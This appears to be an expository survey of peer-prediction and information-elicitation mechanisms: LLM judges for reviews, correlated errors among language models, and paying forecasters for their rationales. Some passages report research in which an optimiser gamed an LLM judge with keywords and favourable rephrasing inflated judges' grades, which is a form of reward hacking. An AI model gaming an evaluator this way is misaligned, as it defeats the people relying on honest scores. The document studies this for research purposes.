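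On paper reviews, faithful versions averaged 0.90 and low-effort ones 0.89, while reviews by human experts averaged 0.82. The generated reviews all began with a summary of the paper, which probably gave the critic all the information it needed. Rewarding reviewers by this score would therefore give them little reason to read past the introduction.

Comparing every text with every other took 870 comparisons per source. Robertson's later paper cuts that number by about two thirds with almost no effect on the ranking of the agents (a rank correlation of 0.97). Replacing the GPT-4o-mini critic with Llama 3 changed the ranking more (a correlation of 0.87).

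### Human ratings and resistance to manipulation

Researchers usually validate a text score by checking whether it agrees with human ratings on texts whose writers were not trying to raise the score. Writers who are trying to raise it will look for places where the score and the human ratings disagree. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic optimiser built to raise the grades a model judge gave. It found, unprompted, that using keywords the judge responded to was easier than becoming more precise.

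In their 2026 comparison, Xu and colleagues therefore test agreement with people (*statistical alignment*) separately from resistance to gaming (*strategic alignment*). They use three datasets of reviews, two of summaries and two of answers to questions. Four of the seven have suitable human ratings.

Six changes made the texts worse, and a good score should fall after each of them:

- swapping in a text about something else
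- deleting every other sentence
- deleting sentences and having a model fill the gaps
- rewriting the text from only the abstract, the headline and first paragraph, or the question
- cutting it to about a tenth of its length
- reversing its verdict

Six other changes were meant to inflate the score: rephrasing the text, adding meaningless sentences, and making its opinions more favourable, less favourable, more hedged or more extreme. The score should not rise after any of them. Not every change suited every dataset, so there were 37 tests of the first kind of change and 30 of this second kind.

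The team also built a new score by applying total variation to individual statements. A language model splits a reference text into statements and checks which of them the candidate's text supports. The score is the share of statements supported in a reference on the same subject minus the share supported in references on other subjects. A review that supports 60% of the statements in another review of the same paper and 10% of those in reviews of other papers scores 0.5. Praise that would fit any paper raises both shares, so its effect tends to cancel out.

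| Score | Correlation, student reviews (two sets) | Correlation, summaries | Correlation, medical answers | Failed to fall (of 37) | Rose (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini as judge | 0.54, 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 5 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 0.51, 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 4 | 18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 0.46, 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 5 | 20 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.49, 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 10 | 26 |
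| GEM | 0.46, 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 5 | 7 |
| Total variation, whole texts | 0.29, 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 15 | 0 |
| Total variation, statements | 0.20, 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 3 | 0 |

The model judges' scores agreed best with human ratings but were by far the easiest to manipulate. Making a review more favourable raised the grade GPT-4o-mini gave it by more than a standard deviation in all three review datasets. Anyone choosing a score by its correlation with human ratings would have chosen one of these judges.

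A perfect record in the last column is weak evidence by itself, because a score passes if it doesn't rise by a statistically significant amount. A random number would pass all 30 of those tests and fail nearly all of the other 37. The total-variation score for whole texts failed 15 of the 37. The statement-level score did well on both sets of tests, which makes it the most robust of the seven. Its critic was Claude Haiku 4.5, which was fooled 20 times as a judge, so the improvement came from asking the same model a different question.

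Rephrasing raised GEM's scores less than the judges' scores but more than the statement-level score. In the 2024 test, it did not raise GEM's scores significantly. On reviews from ICLR 2026, it raised them by 0.07 standard deviations, compared with 0.25 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.17 for GPT-5-mini. The new test allowed the rewriting model to reorganise the review, which may have made it easier to match with the reference.

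The comparison also shows how much the results depend on the estimated probabilities. The team applied four formulas to the same predictor's probabilities. With exact probabilities, GEM's formula and one other would both average to the mutual information. On the two sets of student reviews, GEM's scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.46 and 0.48, while the other formula's correlated at −0.22 and −0.36. The other formula subtracts a ratio of probabilities without taking its logarithm, so a single overestimated ratio can probably outweigh everything else.

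All three of the statement-level score's failures involved texts rewritten from very little context, either a headline and first paragraph or just a question. The judges often preferred these texts to the originals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded medical answers 1.2 standard deviations higher when a model had rewritten them from the question. The higher grades may be deserved, since a capable model can sometimes write a better answer than the original.

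### Shared content that helps nobody

The data processing inequality compares a report with everything the reviewer observed, and a good explanation leaves most of that out. Suppose a reviewer notices that a paper has no control group, contains 14 figures, and thanks a laboratory in Oslo. Her honest review mentions only the missing control group. If her peers tend to mention the figures and the laboratory, she can raise her score by mentioning them too. The inequality still holds, because her report now contains more of what she saw, but the judge learns nothing useful from the addition.

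Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge that agents may add "shared but unhelpful overlap" and that their guarantee covers only agents who rework their own signals independently. They did not test an agent that packs in as much detail about the source as possible. The score's upper limit of 1 restricts how far such an agent can inflate its score, but the agent could still outscore more useful ones. They advise using the score alongside expert judgement instead of ranking texts by it alone.

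A similar problem had already arisen with GEM when Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues used it to score language models' reviews of the ICLR 2023 papers. Several large models outscored the human reviewers, even when the predictor could see the abstract. The researchers suspected that the models were repeating strengths and weaknesses that the papers' authors had stated, which human reviewers often leave out. When they also gave the predictor a summary of those points, the human reviewers scored highest. This remedy works only for unhelpful content that the designer has thought of in advance.

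The formula for the statement-level score has another weakness. It measures only whether a text supports the statements in the references, so a claim that appears in none of them does not lower the score. A reviewer could list every criticism that is more likely to apply to this paper than to others, without checking any of them, and be rewarded for those that happen to match the references. GEM would at least penalise the wrong guesses, because they make the peer's actual review less probable. None of the six manipulations in the 2026 comparison uses this strategy.

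Xu and colleagues recommend that future tests include an adversary that searches freely for ways to raise the score. Training a language model on such a score is effectively this kind of search, and *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) already uses estimated mutual information to set how strongly a model learns from each of its answers.

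## Knowledge that no peer has and errors that all peers share

Even if a mechanism measured mutual information perfectly, an agent's expected payment would depend on what her report reveals about her peers' reports, while the judge wants to know what it reveals about the truth. A report that is informative about one is usually informative about the other, because the peers have examined the same item, but it can also reveal a lot about the peers' reports and nothing about the truth, or the reverse.

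Suppose a journal receives proofs, half of them sound, and pays each reviewer the mutual information between her report and a peer's. The table compares three things she might report, in nats:

| What she reports | Information about whether the proof is sound | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Her impression, right 80% of the time, like her peer's | 0.193 | 0.066 |
| Whether there is a hidden flaw, which only she can detect | 0.693 | 0 |
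| A rumour, no better than a coin flip, that her peer also repeats | 0 | 0.693 |

### The lone expert

In the second row, an expert spends a day on one lemma and finds that it divides by a quantity that can be zero. No other reviewer checks that step. Her remark may be the only part of her review that the editor needs, but she earns nothing extra for it if the generative mechanism's predictor correctly predicts that peers never notice such flaws, because the remark then does not change the probability of the peer's review. She does even worse if the predictor predicts that a peer will mention the flaw. With the probabilities used earlier for the missing control group, she loses 0.2 nats by reporting it.

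An expert who can give only one answer has a reason to give a false one if her pay depends on matching other people. *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) uses the example of asking which US state is closest to Africa. Most people guess Florida, but the answer is Maine. Someone who knows this may still say Florida to match the others.

The Bayesian Truth Serum can reward experts who are in the minority, because they often know that others will disagree with them. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. In the example, 80% wrongly say yes and predict that 95% will agree with them. The other 20% know that the capital is Harrisburg and predict that 80% will get it wrong. The geometric mean of the predictions for "no" is 6.6%, so "no"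 has an information score of ln(0.20/0.066) = +1.11 and "yes" has −0.14. This requires a sizeable minority, however. If one person in a thousand knows the answer and the others expect a few per cent to say no, "no" is less common than predicted and the expert's answer gets a negative information score.

### The rumour

In the third row, every reviewer has heard the same rumour about each proof, and a separate coin flip determines each rumour. Reviewers who all repeat the rumours always agree, and they earn ten times as much as honest ones. Comparing reports on different items doesn't remove their advantage. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, repeating the rumour earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 points and reporting an honest impression earns 0.18.

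The data processing inequality still holds, because the rumour is part of what each reviewer has observed. Honest reporting also remains an equilibrium, since a reviewer gains nothing by repeating a rumour that her peers leave out. But reviewers earn much less in that equilibrium than in the one where everyone repeats the rumour.

Reviewers could also agree without a rumour, by writing "good" whenever an item's title has an even number of letters. This takes little effort and gives them all the same answer.

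### Cheap signals and occasional checks

*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) models this problem. Each agent can get two signals about an item. The useful one takes effort. The other takes no effort and is identical for every agent, but is unrelated to the item's quality. As in most mechanisms since Miller and colleagues' original, the mechanism's operator doesn't know how the signals are distributed.

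They prove that no such mechanism can ensure that honest work is the best equilibrium for the agents. Take two kinds of signal that the mechanism can elicit, and suppose it pays at least as much for the first as for the second. Its payments depend only on the reports, so they are the same whichever kind the judge wants. If the judge wants the second kind and the first takes less effort, agents earn at least as much from the first and also save the effort. The two kinds can even have the same distribution, in which case the saved effort alone makes the first more attractive.

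A teacher can break the tie by having an assistant grade some of the essays. With probability *p*, the teacher pays a student grader for agreeing with the assistant. The rest of the time, the grader gets either a peer-prediction score or a fixed sum. Gao and colleagues prove that the peer scores don't reduce the number of checks the teacher needs.

Suppose half of the essays are good, graders who read them are right 80% of the time, and the assistant is always right. Reading an essay takes effort that a grader values at 0.06 points. All scores follow Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. When the assistant checks an essay, an honest grader expects 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 points, and a grader who judges by the title expects zero.

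- With a fixed sum for unchecked essays, honest work pays if 0.30*p* is at least 0.06. Checking 20% of the essays is enough, whatever the other graders do.
- With peer scores for unchecked essays, graders who all use the title expect 0.50(1 − *p*), while honest ones expect 0.18(1 − *p*) + 0.30*p* − 0.06. Honesty is the better equilibrium only if the assistant checks at least 61%.

Smaller peer scores bring the second figure closer to 20%, but it reaches 20% only when the peer scores are zero. Gao and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, the fixed sum needs no more checks than any mechanism of this type that they knew of. The checks have to outweigh both the effort of doing the work and any reward for coordinating on the title, and a fixed sum offers no reward for coordinating.

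The comparison sets a demanding standard for peer prediction by requiring honesty to be the best equilibrium. If the graders in the example trust each other to be honest, peer scores alone make the work worthwhile, since 0.18 is more than 0.06, and the teacher needs no checks. The result is therefore most relevant where agents can easily coordinate, as students in one class can. Gao and colleagues also assume that rewards cost the judge nothing, which is true of marks but not of money. They had already used the fixed-sum version in a large class over three years and report that it worked well.

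Gao and colleagues describe a proposal by Luca de Alfaro and others that also combines checks with peer scores, by arranging students in a tree. Assistants check the students at the top, and each lower layer earns peer scores against the layer above it. Honesty is then the only equilibrium, because the checks make the top layer honest, which makes the next layer honest, and so on down. Each student has to know which layer she is in.

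Occasional checks solve the rumour problem, because the assistant's grades don't depend on rumours. The checks help the lone expert only if the assistant also sees the flaw. An assistant who grades the proof without reading her remark may miss the flaw, as her peers did. It is better to have the assistant verify her remark, which is usually easier than finding the flaw.

### Paying only for what the cheap signals leave out

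Kong and Schoenebeck assume that people who work harder or know more can predict what others will say. For example, a student who has read an essay carefully also knows how long it is and how well it is written. Their mechanism lets her report these easily formed impressions alongside her opinion of the essay's quality. It pays for each kind of information separately, counting only what the kinds that take less effort to get do not already reveal.

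In their example, half of the essays are long, and everyone can see which. Good essays usually have good writing. Graders judge the writing correctly 90% of the time and the quality 70% of the time. The table shows the mutual information between two graders' signals, in nats, when the second grader has read the essay:

| What the first grader examines | About length | About writing, beyond length | About quality, beyond both | Total |
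|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.6931 | 0 | 0 | 0.6931 |
| Length and writing | 0.6931 | 0.2218 | 0.0041 | 0.9190 |
| Length, writing and quality | 0.6931 | 0.2259 | 0.0115 | 0.9305 |

If the mechanism paid for total information, judging an essay's quality would raise a grader's pay by only about 1%. Kong and Schoenebeck instead give each column its own rate. Suppose examining length, writing and quality takes the more efficient graders 5 units of effort, while stopping at writing takes 2. The lowest rates that make the full job worthwhile are almost nothing for length, 0.56 per nat for writing and 424 per nat for quality. The full job earns 5 units, which covers the effort, while stopping at writing earns 1.86, which doesn't.

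With rates this unequal, the two kinds of grader differ by only 0.0074 nats in the quality column, so an error of that size in the estimates could remove the incentive to judge quality.

This approach gives the rumour a rate close to zero, provided the mechanism can identify it as a signal that takes little effort to obtain. One version has to know in advance which signals these are, and another learns this from a large number of items. Lu and colleagues took from this mechanism the idea of showing their predictor a synopsis. But a designer cannot list every feature that reviewers might coordinate on, such as the number of letters in a title. The approach also does not help the lone expert, because its guarantee requires at least two people for whom the most demanding work is worthwhile. The first expert's finding can earn money only if a second expert reports it too.

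### Choosing different peers

The journal could also choose its reviewers more carefully. A second specialist in the same field might spot the bad lemma, and a reviewer from another country might not have heard the rumour. But the expert needs a peer who knows what she knows, and the rumour becomes worthless only if that peer hasn't heard it. This is hard to arrange because people who share a speciality tend to share its rumours and mistaken conventions too. Any reviewers the journal chooses can also still use the title, since they all see it.

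### Surrogate scoring rules

Liu and colleagues try to pay for accuracy instead of agreement. Their surrogate scoring rules start with a stand-in for the truth that is sometimes wrong. Let *a* be the share of true claims that the stand-in marks as false, and *b* the share of false claims that it marks as true. If an ordinary proper scoring rule would give a forecast the score *S*₁ for a true claim and *S*₀ for a false one, the surrogate score is

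- [(1 − *b*)*S*₁ − *aS*₀] / (1 − *a* − *b*) if the stand-in says the claim is true
- [(1 − *a*)*S*₀ − *bS*₁] / (1 − *a* − *b*) if the stand-in says it is false.

The stand-in's errors cancel on average. Suppose the stand-in is wrong 20% of the time, whether the claim is true or false, and a forecaster gives a claim an 80% chance of being true. Under the quadratic score, she would get 0.96 if the claim is true and 0.36 if it is false. The surrogate score is 1.16 when the stand-in is "true" and 0.16 when it is "false". If the claim is true, she expects 0.8 × 1.16 + 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.96, the same score she would get if the judge knew the truth.

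The stand-in comes from a randomly chosen peer's forecast. To estimate its error rates, the mechanism counts how often one peer, two peers and three peers say "true" about the same claim. These three frequencies give three equations for *a*, *b* and the share of true claims. The equations have two solutions, so the judge must know whether more than half of the claims are true to choose between them. The payments become much noisier as peers become less accurate. If peers are right 55% of the time instead of 80%, the variance is about 36 times as large.

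In tests on 14 sets of human forecasts, surrogate scores reflected forecasters' true accuracy better than other peer-prediction methods did. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes a project that surveyed forecasters on whether scientific findings would replicate and gave more weight to those with higher surrogate scores.

All of this depends on the peers making independent mistakes. If they do, the rule corrects for their errors, so an expert who knows more than they do gets full credit for her accuracy. But if every peer misses the same hidden flaw, the rule cannot detect the error. It is even worse if every peer repeats a rumour that labels 60% of claims true, because the three frequencies are then all 60%. The equations then imply that 60% of the claims are true and that the peers never make mistakes, so an honest expert loses money whenever she contradicts the rumour. Liu and colleagues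 accept that no mechanism can elicit truthful forecasts without access to the truth when agents share side information like this.

### Language models as peers

A judge can use any number of language models as peers at little cost, but models trained on similar data may share false beliefs and gaps in knowledge.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. For 349 models on another set of questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company had more errors in common, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. More accurate models may therefore be less independent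 as peers.

Kim and colleagues also found the lone-expert problem when they used one model's answers to grade the others. This method overrated models weaker than the grader, because mistakes they shared with it counted as correct. It underrated stronger models, because their correct answers counted as wrong wherever the grader had made a mistake.

How many independent peers is a group of models worth? Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. There were 1,000 sentence pairs, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. Whether one model was wrong had an average correlation of 0.39 with whether another was. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into the number of independent votes that the panel is worth:

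9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only about 2.6 effective votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, while nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs. Kohli calculated that fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent, after allowing for some pairs being harder than others. Some of the shared errors may reflect a different reading of the task, since the models called far too many pairs contradictory. People did better, with 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the three datasets.

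Peer prediction would reward these shared mistakes as if they were knowledge. If two models are each right 80% of the time on balanced yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of questions and each earns a reward of 0.066 nats. If their errors have a correlation of 0.39, they agree on 80% of questions and each earns 0.20 nats, two thirds of which comes from the correlation between their errors.

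The problem is smaller in subjects where wrong answers vary more. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that models almost never agreed unanimously on a wrong answer in competition mathematics. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, unanimous panels were right only 76.9% of the time, because the models often applied the same mistaken convention. Numerical answers can be wrong in many different ways, while a multiple-choice question may have one especially tempting wrong option.

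In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so when the majority was wrong, there was usually a model or a small minority that was right and that peer scores would have penalised. Some of those right answers were probably lucky guesses, since 15 models have many chances to guess correctly.

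Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested whether combining models' answers can replace checking them. They asked five open models yes-or-no questions on facts, common sense, expert knowledge and future events, and collected 25 answers per model. They tried majority voting, three weighted versions, and the *surprisingly popular* rule, which picks the answer that is more common than the models predicted. None was consistently better than a single answer, despite using 25 times as many answers.

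The surprisingly popular rule did so badly on the expert questions that choosing the opposite answer would have been right 80% of the time. That test had only 35 questions, and they came from an exam whose makers had left out questions that leading models could answer, so the models were bound to do badly. On the other sets, the rule's signal was no better than chance. The models could predict each other's answers well, but there was no sign among them of the informed minority that the Philadelphia example relies on.

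The same researchers also gave models 10,000 random strings of characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. No answer was correct, yet some pairs of models agreed well above chance, with a chance-corrected agreement of up to 0.35, where 1 is perfect. Models can therefore make the same arbitrary choices without having learned any of the same facts. The problem is more basic when the peers are several answers from one model. Mytsyk and colleagues, who use such peers, acknowledge that the signal in their theory is the model's own belief and not the correct answer.

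Agreement between models is even less informative after they talk to each other. *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (2026) describes tests in which three agents answered medical exam questions before and after consulting. On one exam, when all three initially agreed, the final answer was right 81% to 94% of the time, depending on the model. When consultation turned a two-to-one split into unanimity, the final answer was right only 58% to 63% of the time, and a judge who saw only the final votes could not tell the two cases apart.

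Denisov-Blanch and colleagues would use agreement among models mainly to decide which questions need checking. They expect better results from models with access to outside evidence, models trained on separate data or for different goals, and checkers trained on answers that people have verified. Each of these gives the judge information that the peers do not share.

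## Paying for the reasons behind a forecast

Two consultants study a new product for a firm, and each gives it a 70% chance of making money. If everyone started at 50% and the two looked at separate evidence, the firm should put the chance at about 84%, since (0.7 × 0.7) / (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) ≈ 0.84. If both read the same market report and nothing else, the firm should stay at 70%. A firm that hears only the two numbers may treat shared evidence as separate and count it twice. This can happen even when the evidence is sound, so it is a different problem from the rumours and shared mistakes that corrupt peer scores.

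Srinivasan and colleagues propose paying forecasters for a *rationale*, a stated reason that shows which evidence a forecast rests on. In their main mechanism, the judge can score the forecast once the outcome is known, but nobody ever checks the reasons. They know of no earlier mechanism that gives people an incentive to explain their beliefs, and they think this is because most models of forecasting assume that people's signals are independent of each other once the outcome is given. *Timely Information from Prediction Markets* (2020) shows that, under this assumption, a forecaster needs only the group's current forecast to combine her own signal correctly with everyone else's, so she doesn't need their reasons.

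### Counting each piece of evidence once

In the model of Srinivasan and colleagues, evidence comes in separate pieces, or atoms, and each expert holds some of them. Experts take turns, and each expert's evidence has a shared part, which earlier experts also hold, and a *residual* part, which is new. Listeners can tell the two parts apart only by comparing rationales, so a single rationale does not help.

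The model represents beliefs as *log-odds*, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) for a probability *p*, because separate pieces of evidence then add up. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 50%, 1 to 73% and 2 to 88%.

Suppose there are eight equally informative pieces of evidence about the product. If the product is going to succeed, each piece raises the log-odds by 0.25 on average. Three experts hold four pieces each:

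- The first holds A, B, C and D.
- The second holds A, B, E and F.
- The third holds A, C, E and G.

Each pair of experts shares two pieces, and no expert has H. A listener who starts at even odds and reads all three rationales can count each of the seven known pieces once, so her expected log-odds are 7 × 0.25 = 1.75, which corresponds to a probability of about 85%.

With only the three forecasts, she might add up their log-odds and get 3, or 95%, which is far too confident. If she knows that any two experts share half of their evidence, her best method is to halve the sum, which gives 1.5, or 82%. Even then, only B, C and E get their proper weight. She counts A one and a half times because all three experts hold it, and D, F and G only half because just one expert holds each.

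For the general formulas, let ρ be the share of evidence that any two experts have in common, and τ the average rise in log-odds from one expert's evidence if the event is going to happen. Let λ be the change in log-odds that an expert's whole evidence justifies, and ψ the change that her new evidence justifies. After *t* experts, the listener's log-odds are:

- without rationales, the prior log-odds plus (λ₁ + … + λ*ₜ*) / (1 + (*t* − 1)ρ)
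- with rationales, the prior log-odds plus ψ₁ + … + ψ*ₜ*.

If the event is going to happen, the expected changes are *t*τ / (1 + (*t* − 1)ρ) without rationales and

τ × [1 + (1 − ρ) × (1 − (1 − ρ)^(α(*t* − 1))) / (1 − (1 − ρ)^α)]

with them. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly new experts run out of new evidence. In the example, ρ is 0.5 and τ, α and the prior odds are all 1, so the expected log-odds are 3/2 = 1.5 without rationales and 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75 with them.

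Srinivasan and colleagues prove that rationales never lower the expected change, and that they make no difference if the experts have either nothing or everything in common. The table shows expected log-odds for other numbers of experts, with ρ still at 0.5:

| Experts | Without rationales | With rationales, α = 1 | With rationales, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
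| 3 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 1.85 |
| 5 | 1.67 | 1.94 | 2.28 |
| Unlimited | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.71 |

When α is 1, rationales only help the listener reach the same accuracy sooner than forecasts alone would. When α is smaller, more of the overlap between experts consists of the same few pieces of information that they all know, and each new expert adds more information of her own. Forecasts alone then never make the listener as accurate as rationales do, because every forecast includes the shared information, whose errors do not average out however many experts speak.

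The model probably overstates the value of bare forecasts, because it assumes that listeners know exactly how much evidence the experts share. It also overstates the value of rationales, because it assumes that every reader recognises when two rationales describe the same evidence.

### Paying for improvements

Srinivasan and colleagues pay a series of forecasters with a *market scoring rule*, invented by the economist Robin Hanson. Each forecaster in turn may change a single public forecast. Once the outcome is known, she receives the score of her forecast minus the score of the previous one. With the log score, this is ln(new/old), where "new" and "old" are the probabilities that her forecast and the previous one assigned to the actual outcome.

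Suppose the first forecaster moves the public forecast from 50% to 70%, and the second moves it to 85%. If the product makes money, the first gets ln(0.70/0.50) = 0.34 and the second gets ln(0.85/0.70) = 0.19. If it loses money, the first owes 0.51 and the second owes 0.69. A third forecaster who repeats 85% gets nothing, which is why *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes such rules as a way to avoid paying twice for the same information.

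The sponsor's total payment depends only on the first and last forecasts, because the ones in between cancel out. A sponsor who starts at 50% therefore never pays more than ln 2 ≈ 0.69 in total, however many people take part. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, emphasises that paying a group costs the sponsor no more than paying one person.

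Someone who speaks only once does best by being honest, since she cannot change the previous forecast's score, but people who can speak repeatedly may prefer to wait. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) proves that traders reveal what they know immediately if their signals are strong substitutes, meaning each signal is worth less once the others are public. If the signals are strong complements, meaning each is worth more once the others are public, traders wait as long as they can. Two halves of a password are an extreme example of complements. Rationales are also worth more in combination, so experts might well delay them if they had several turns, but Srinivasan and colleagues give each expert only one.

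### The deliberation mechanism

The mechanism has a principal, who wants the forecast and pays for it, a supervisor, who reads the experts' reports, and a series of experts. It works as follows:

1. An expert arrives with her own evidence. She reads all earlier reports and the supervisor's past forecasts, and forms a belief.
2. She reports a probability and decides whether to write a rationale, which takes effort.
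3. The supervisor announces an updated forecast to the principal, and the next expert arrives.
4. When the outcome is known, the principal pays each expert a set rate times the change in the supervisor's log score after her report.
5. The principal pays the supervisor the log score of every forecast she announced, minus the score of the prior each time.

The supervisor has no evidence of her own. If she thinks the experts are honest, her best forecast is the latest expert's, because that expert has already taken account of everything said before. The log score then rewards her for announcing exactly that forecast.

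But if the supervisor copies an expert's number even without a rationale, the expert earns the same either way, so she doesn't bother to write one. This hurts the supervisor and the later experts. In the three-expert example, the supervisor's third forecast improves on the prior by an average of 0.307 nats with rationales and 0.275 without.

The supervisor can prevent this by announcing in advance that she will not change her forecast in response to a report without a rationale. Because the expert is paid a share of any improvement in that forecast, an expert who explains nothing then earns nothing. The supervisor sets the share high enough to cover the expert's effort in explaining.

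In the example, the three experts improve the score by 0.201, 0.074 and 0.032 nats on average. If a rationale takes $20 worth of work, the principal has to offer them at least $100, $270 and $620 per nat, respectively. The later experts have less to add, so they need higher rates, which also expose them to larger losses. At $620 per nat, an expert who moves the forecast from 80% to 85% gains $38 if the product succeeds and loses $178 if it fails.

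These rates cover the cost of an expert's work on average, over everything she might know. But she decides whether to write after she has formed her belief. If she would move the forecast only from 80% to 81%, she expects to earn about 20 cents for $20 worth of work, so she will write nothing. A higher rate makes such cases rarer, but there is always some change too small to be worth explaining. The equilibrium proof doesn't account for these cases because it uses only the average. The principal could fix this by having experts agree, before they look at their evidence, to write an explanation.

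### The supervisor's promise

Suppose the first expert breaks the rule and reports 73% without giving any reasons, while the supervisor's forecast is at 50%. She has good reason to believe the expert, who could only have lost money by giving a false number that she then used. She expects to gain 0.11 nats if she copies the 73%, but nothing on that step if she keeps her promise. The promise therefore works only if she would keep it even when doing so hurts her, but Srinivasan and colleagues prove that announcing her true belief is always best for her.

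Their main theorem describes a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, in which every player's next move is the best one available at every point in the game, given beliefs that follow Bayes' rule. Economists use the concept largely to rule out threats that nobody would carry out, such as the supervisor's. The theorem gets around this by assuming that she has committed herself, so something outside the game has to make her carry out the threat.

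Her reputation might do that if she handles hundreds of questions, because experts would soon notice if she accepted bare numbers. It is much less likely to work for a single question. Copying an unexplained first report gains her 0.20 nats on average, while the rationales in the example add only 0.02 and 0.03 nats to her next two forecasts.

*Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2017) studies an agent who holds verifiable evidence and always wants the highest possible reward. Under natural conditions, a principal who chooses the reward after seeing the evidence gets the same result as one who committed to a policy beforehand. An agent with good evidence would show it, so the principal has reason to be suspicious of silence. In the deliberation mechanism, an agent may stay silent only because writing takes effort, and the supervisor still believes the forecast.

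Software can keep the promise more easily. A website can reject a form if the box for reasons is empty, and Srinivasan and colleagues suggest using a language model as the supervisor, which would need no payment. But experts can write anything in the box. The theoretical model assumes that a false rationale takes as much effort as a true one, and an expert with a language model can now produce a plausible false one with almost no effort.

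### Reasons that fit the number

The theorem establishes an equilibrium in which every expert writes a rationale and everyone is honest, given the supervisor's commitment and high enough rates. This equilibrium is *strictly* truthful for forecasts because the supervisor copies the expert's number, so reporting anything other than their true forecast lowers the expert's expected pay. It is only *weakly* truthful for rationales, because every rationale that supports the same number earns the same amount.

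In the example, suppose every piece of evidence favours the product by exactly 0.25 in log-odds. The second expert's new pieces, E and F, bring the total to 1.5. Instead of describing them, she makes up two conversations with suppliers that would justify the same change. The supervisor announces the same forecast and the expert earns the same money. The third expert then checks the earlier rationales for her own evidence, does not find E or G, and adds both. The forecast rises to log-odds of 2, or 88%, when it should be 1.75, or 85%, because it counts E twice. Rationales are supposed to prevent this double counting.

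The expert loses nothing by lying about her reasons, which is the mechanism's most serious weakness for a judge who wants honest explanations. Any small advantage can therefore lead her to lie. She may want to protect a source or sound more rigorous. If inventing two conversations takes less time than documenting two real findings, lying is strictly better for her.

### Paying for later accuracy

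Srinivasan and colleagues propose also paying each expert a share of the supervisor's future log scores. A false rationale makes it harder for later experts to combine the evidence, so the expert who wrote it would lose money. They say this would make honest rationales strictly best, but they give only a one-sentence explanation and no proof.

In their model, a short argument gives most of the proof that an expert does best by being honest if the others are. If all experts are honest, each later forecast is the correct probability given all the evidence held by the experts so far. If one of them lies, the later forecast is some other function of the same evidence. The log score is strictly proper, so no such function has a higher expected score than the correct probability. Honesty is therefore at least as good as any lie, and strictly better if the lie might change a later forecast.

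Some lies have no such chance. The last expert has no successors to mislead, and an earlier one can safely misdescribe any piece of evidence that nobody else holds, such as F in the example, as long as she replaces it with an invention that nobody else could hold either. The remedy therefore protects evidence that experts share, but not a finding that only one expert could have made, which is often the reason for hiring her.

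The incentive to be honest can also be tiny. The second expert's invented conversations raise the next forecast from 85% to 88%, which lowers its expected score by 0.004 nats. At her rate of $270 per nat, lying costs her about $1 for that forecast, though she loses more if the error persists in later ones. The principal could pay her more for later accuracy, but her income would then depend heavily on how well other people do their work.

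### Experiments with written reasons

Srinivasan and colleagues leave experiments on their rule to future work, and nobody seems to have published a test that pays people or models according to it. Two studies without such payments are relevant to the rule's assumptions.

Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, tested whether language models forecast better after reading each other's reasons. Groups of three models answered 202 yes-or-no questions from a forecasting tournament, then saw the group's forecasts and reasoning and answered again. The table shows the average log loss of each group's median forecast (the log score with its sign reversed, so lower is better):

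| Group | Information | Before | After | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Divided among them | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Three different models | Same for all | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Three copies of one model | Divided among them | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |
| Three copies of one model | Same for all | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |

Reading the others' answers improved forecasts by about 4% when the models were different, but not when they were copies of the same model. The evidence is thin, because only one of the four results is statistically significant, and it would not remain so after a standard correction for testing four times. The theory also predicts a larger benefit when each model has information that the others lack, but the experiment found no sign of this. However, the extra information didn't improve the models' first forecasts either, so there may have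 been little worth sharing. The models always saw forecasts and reasons together, so the experiment cannot show what the reasons added.

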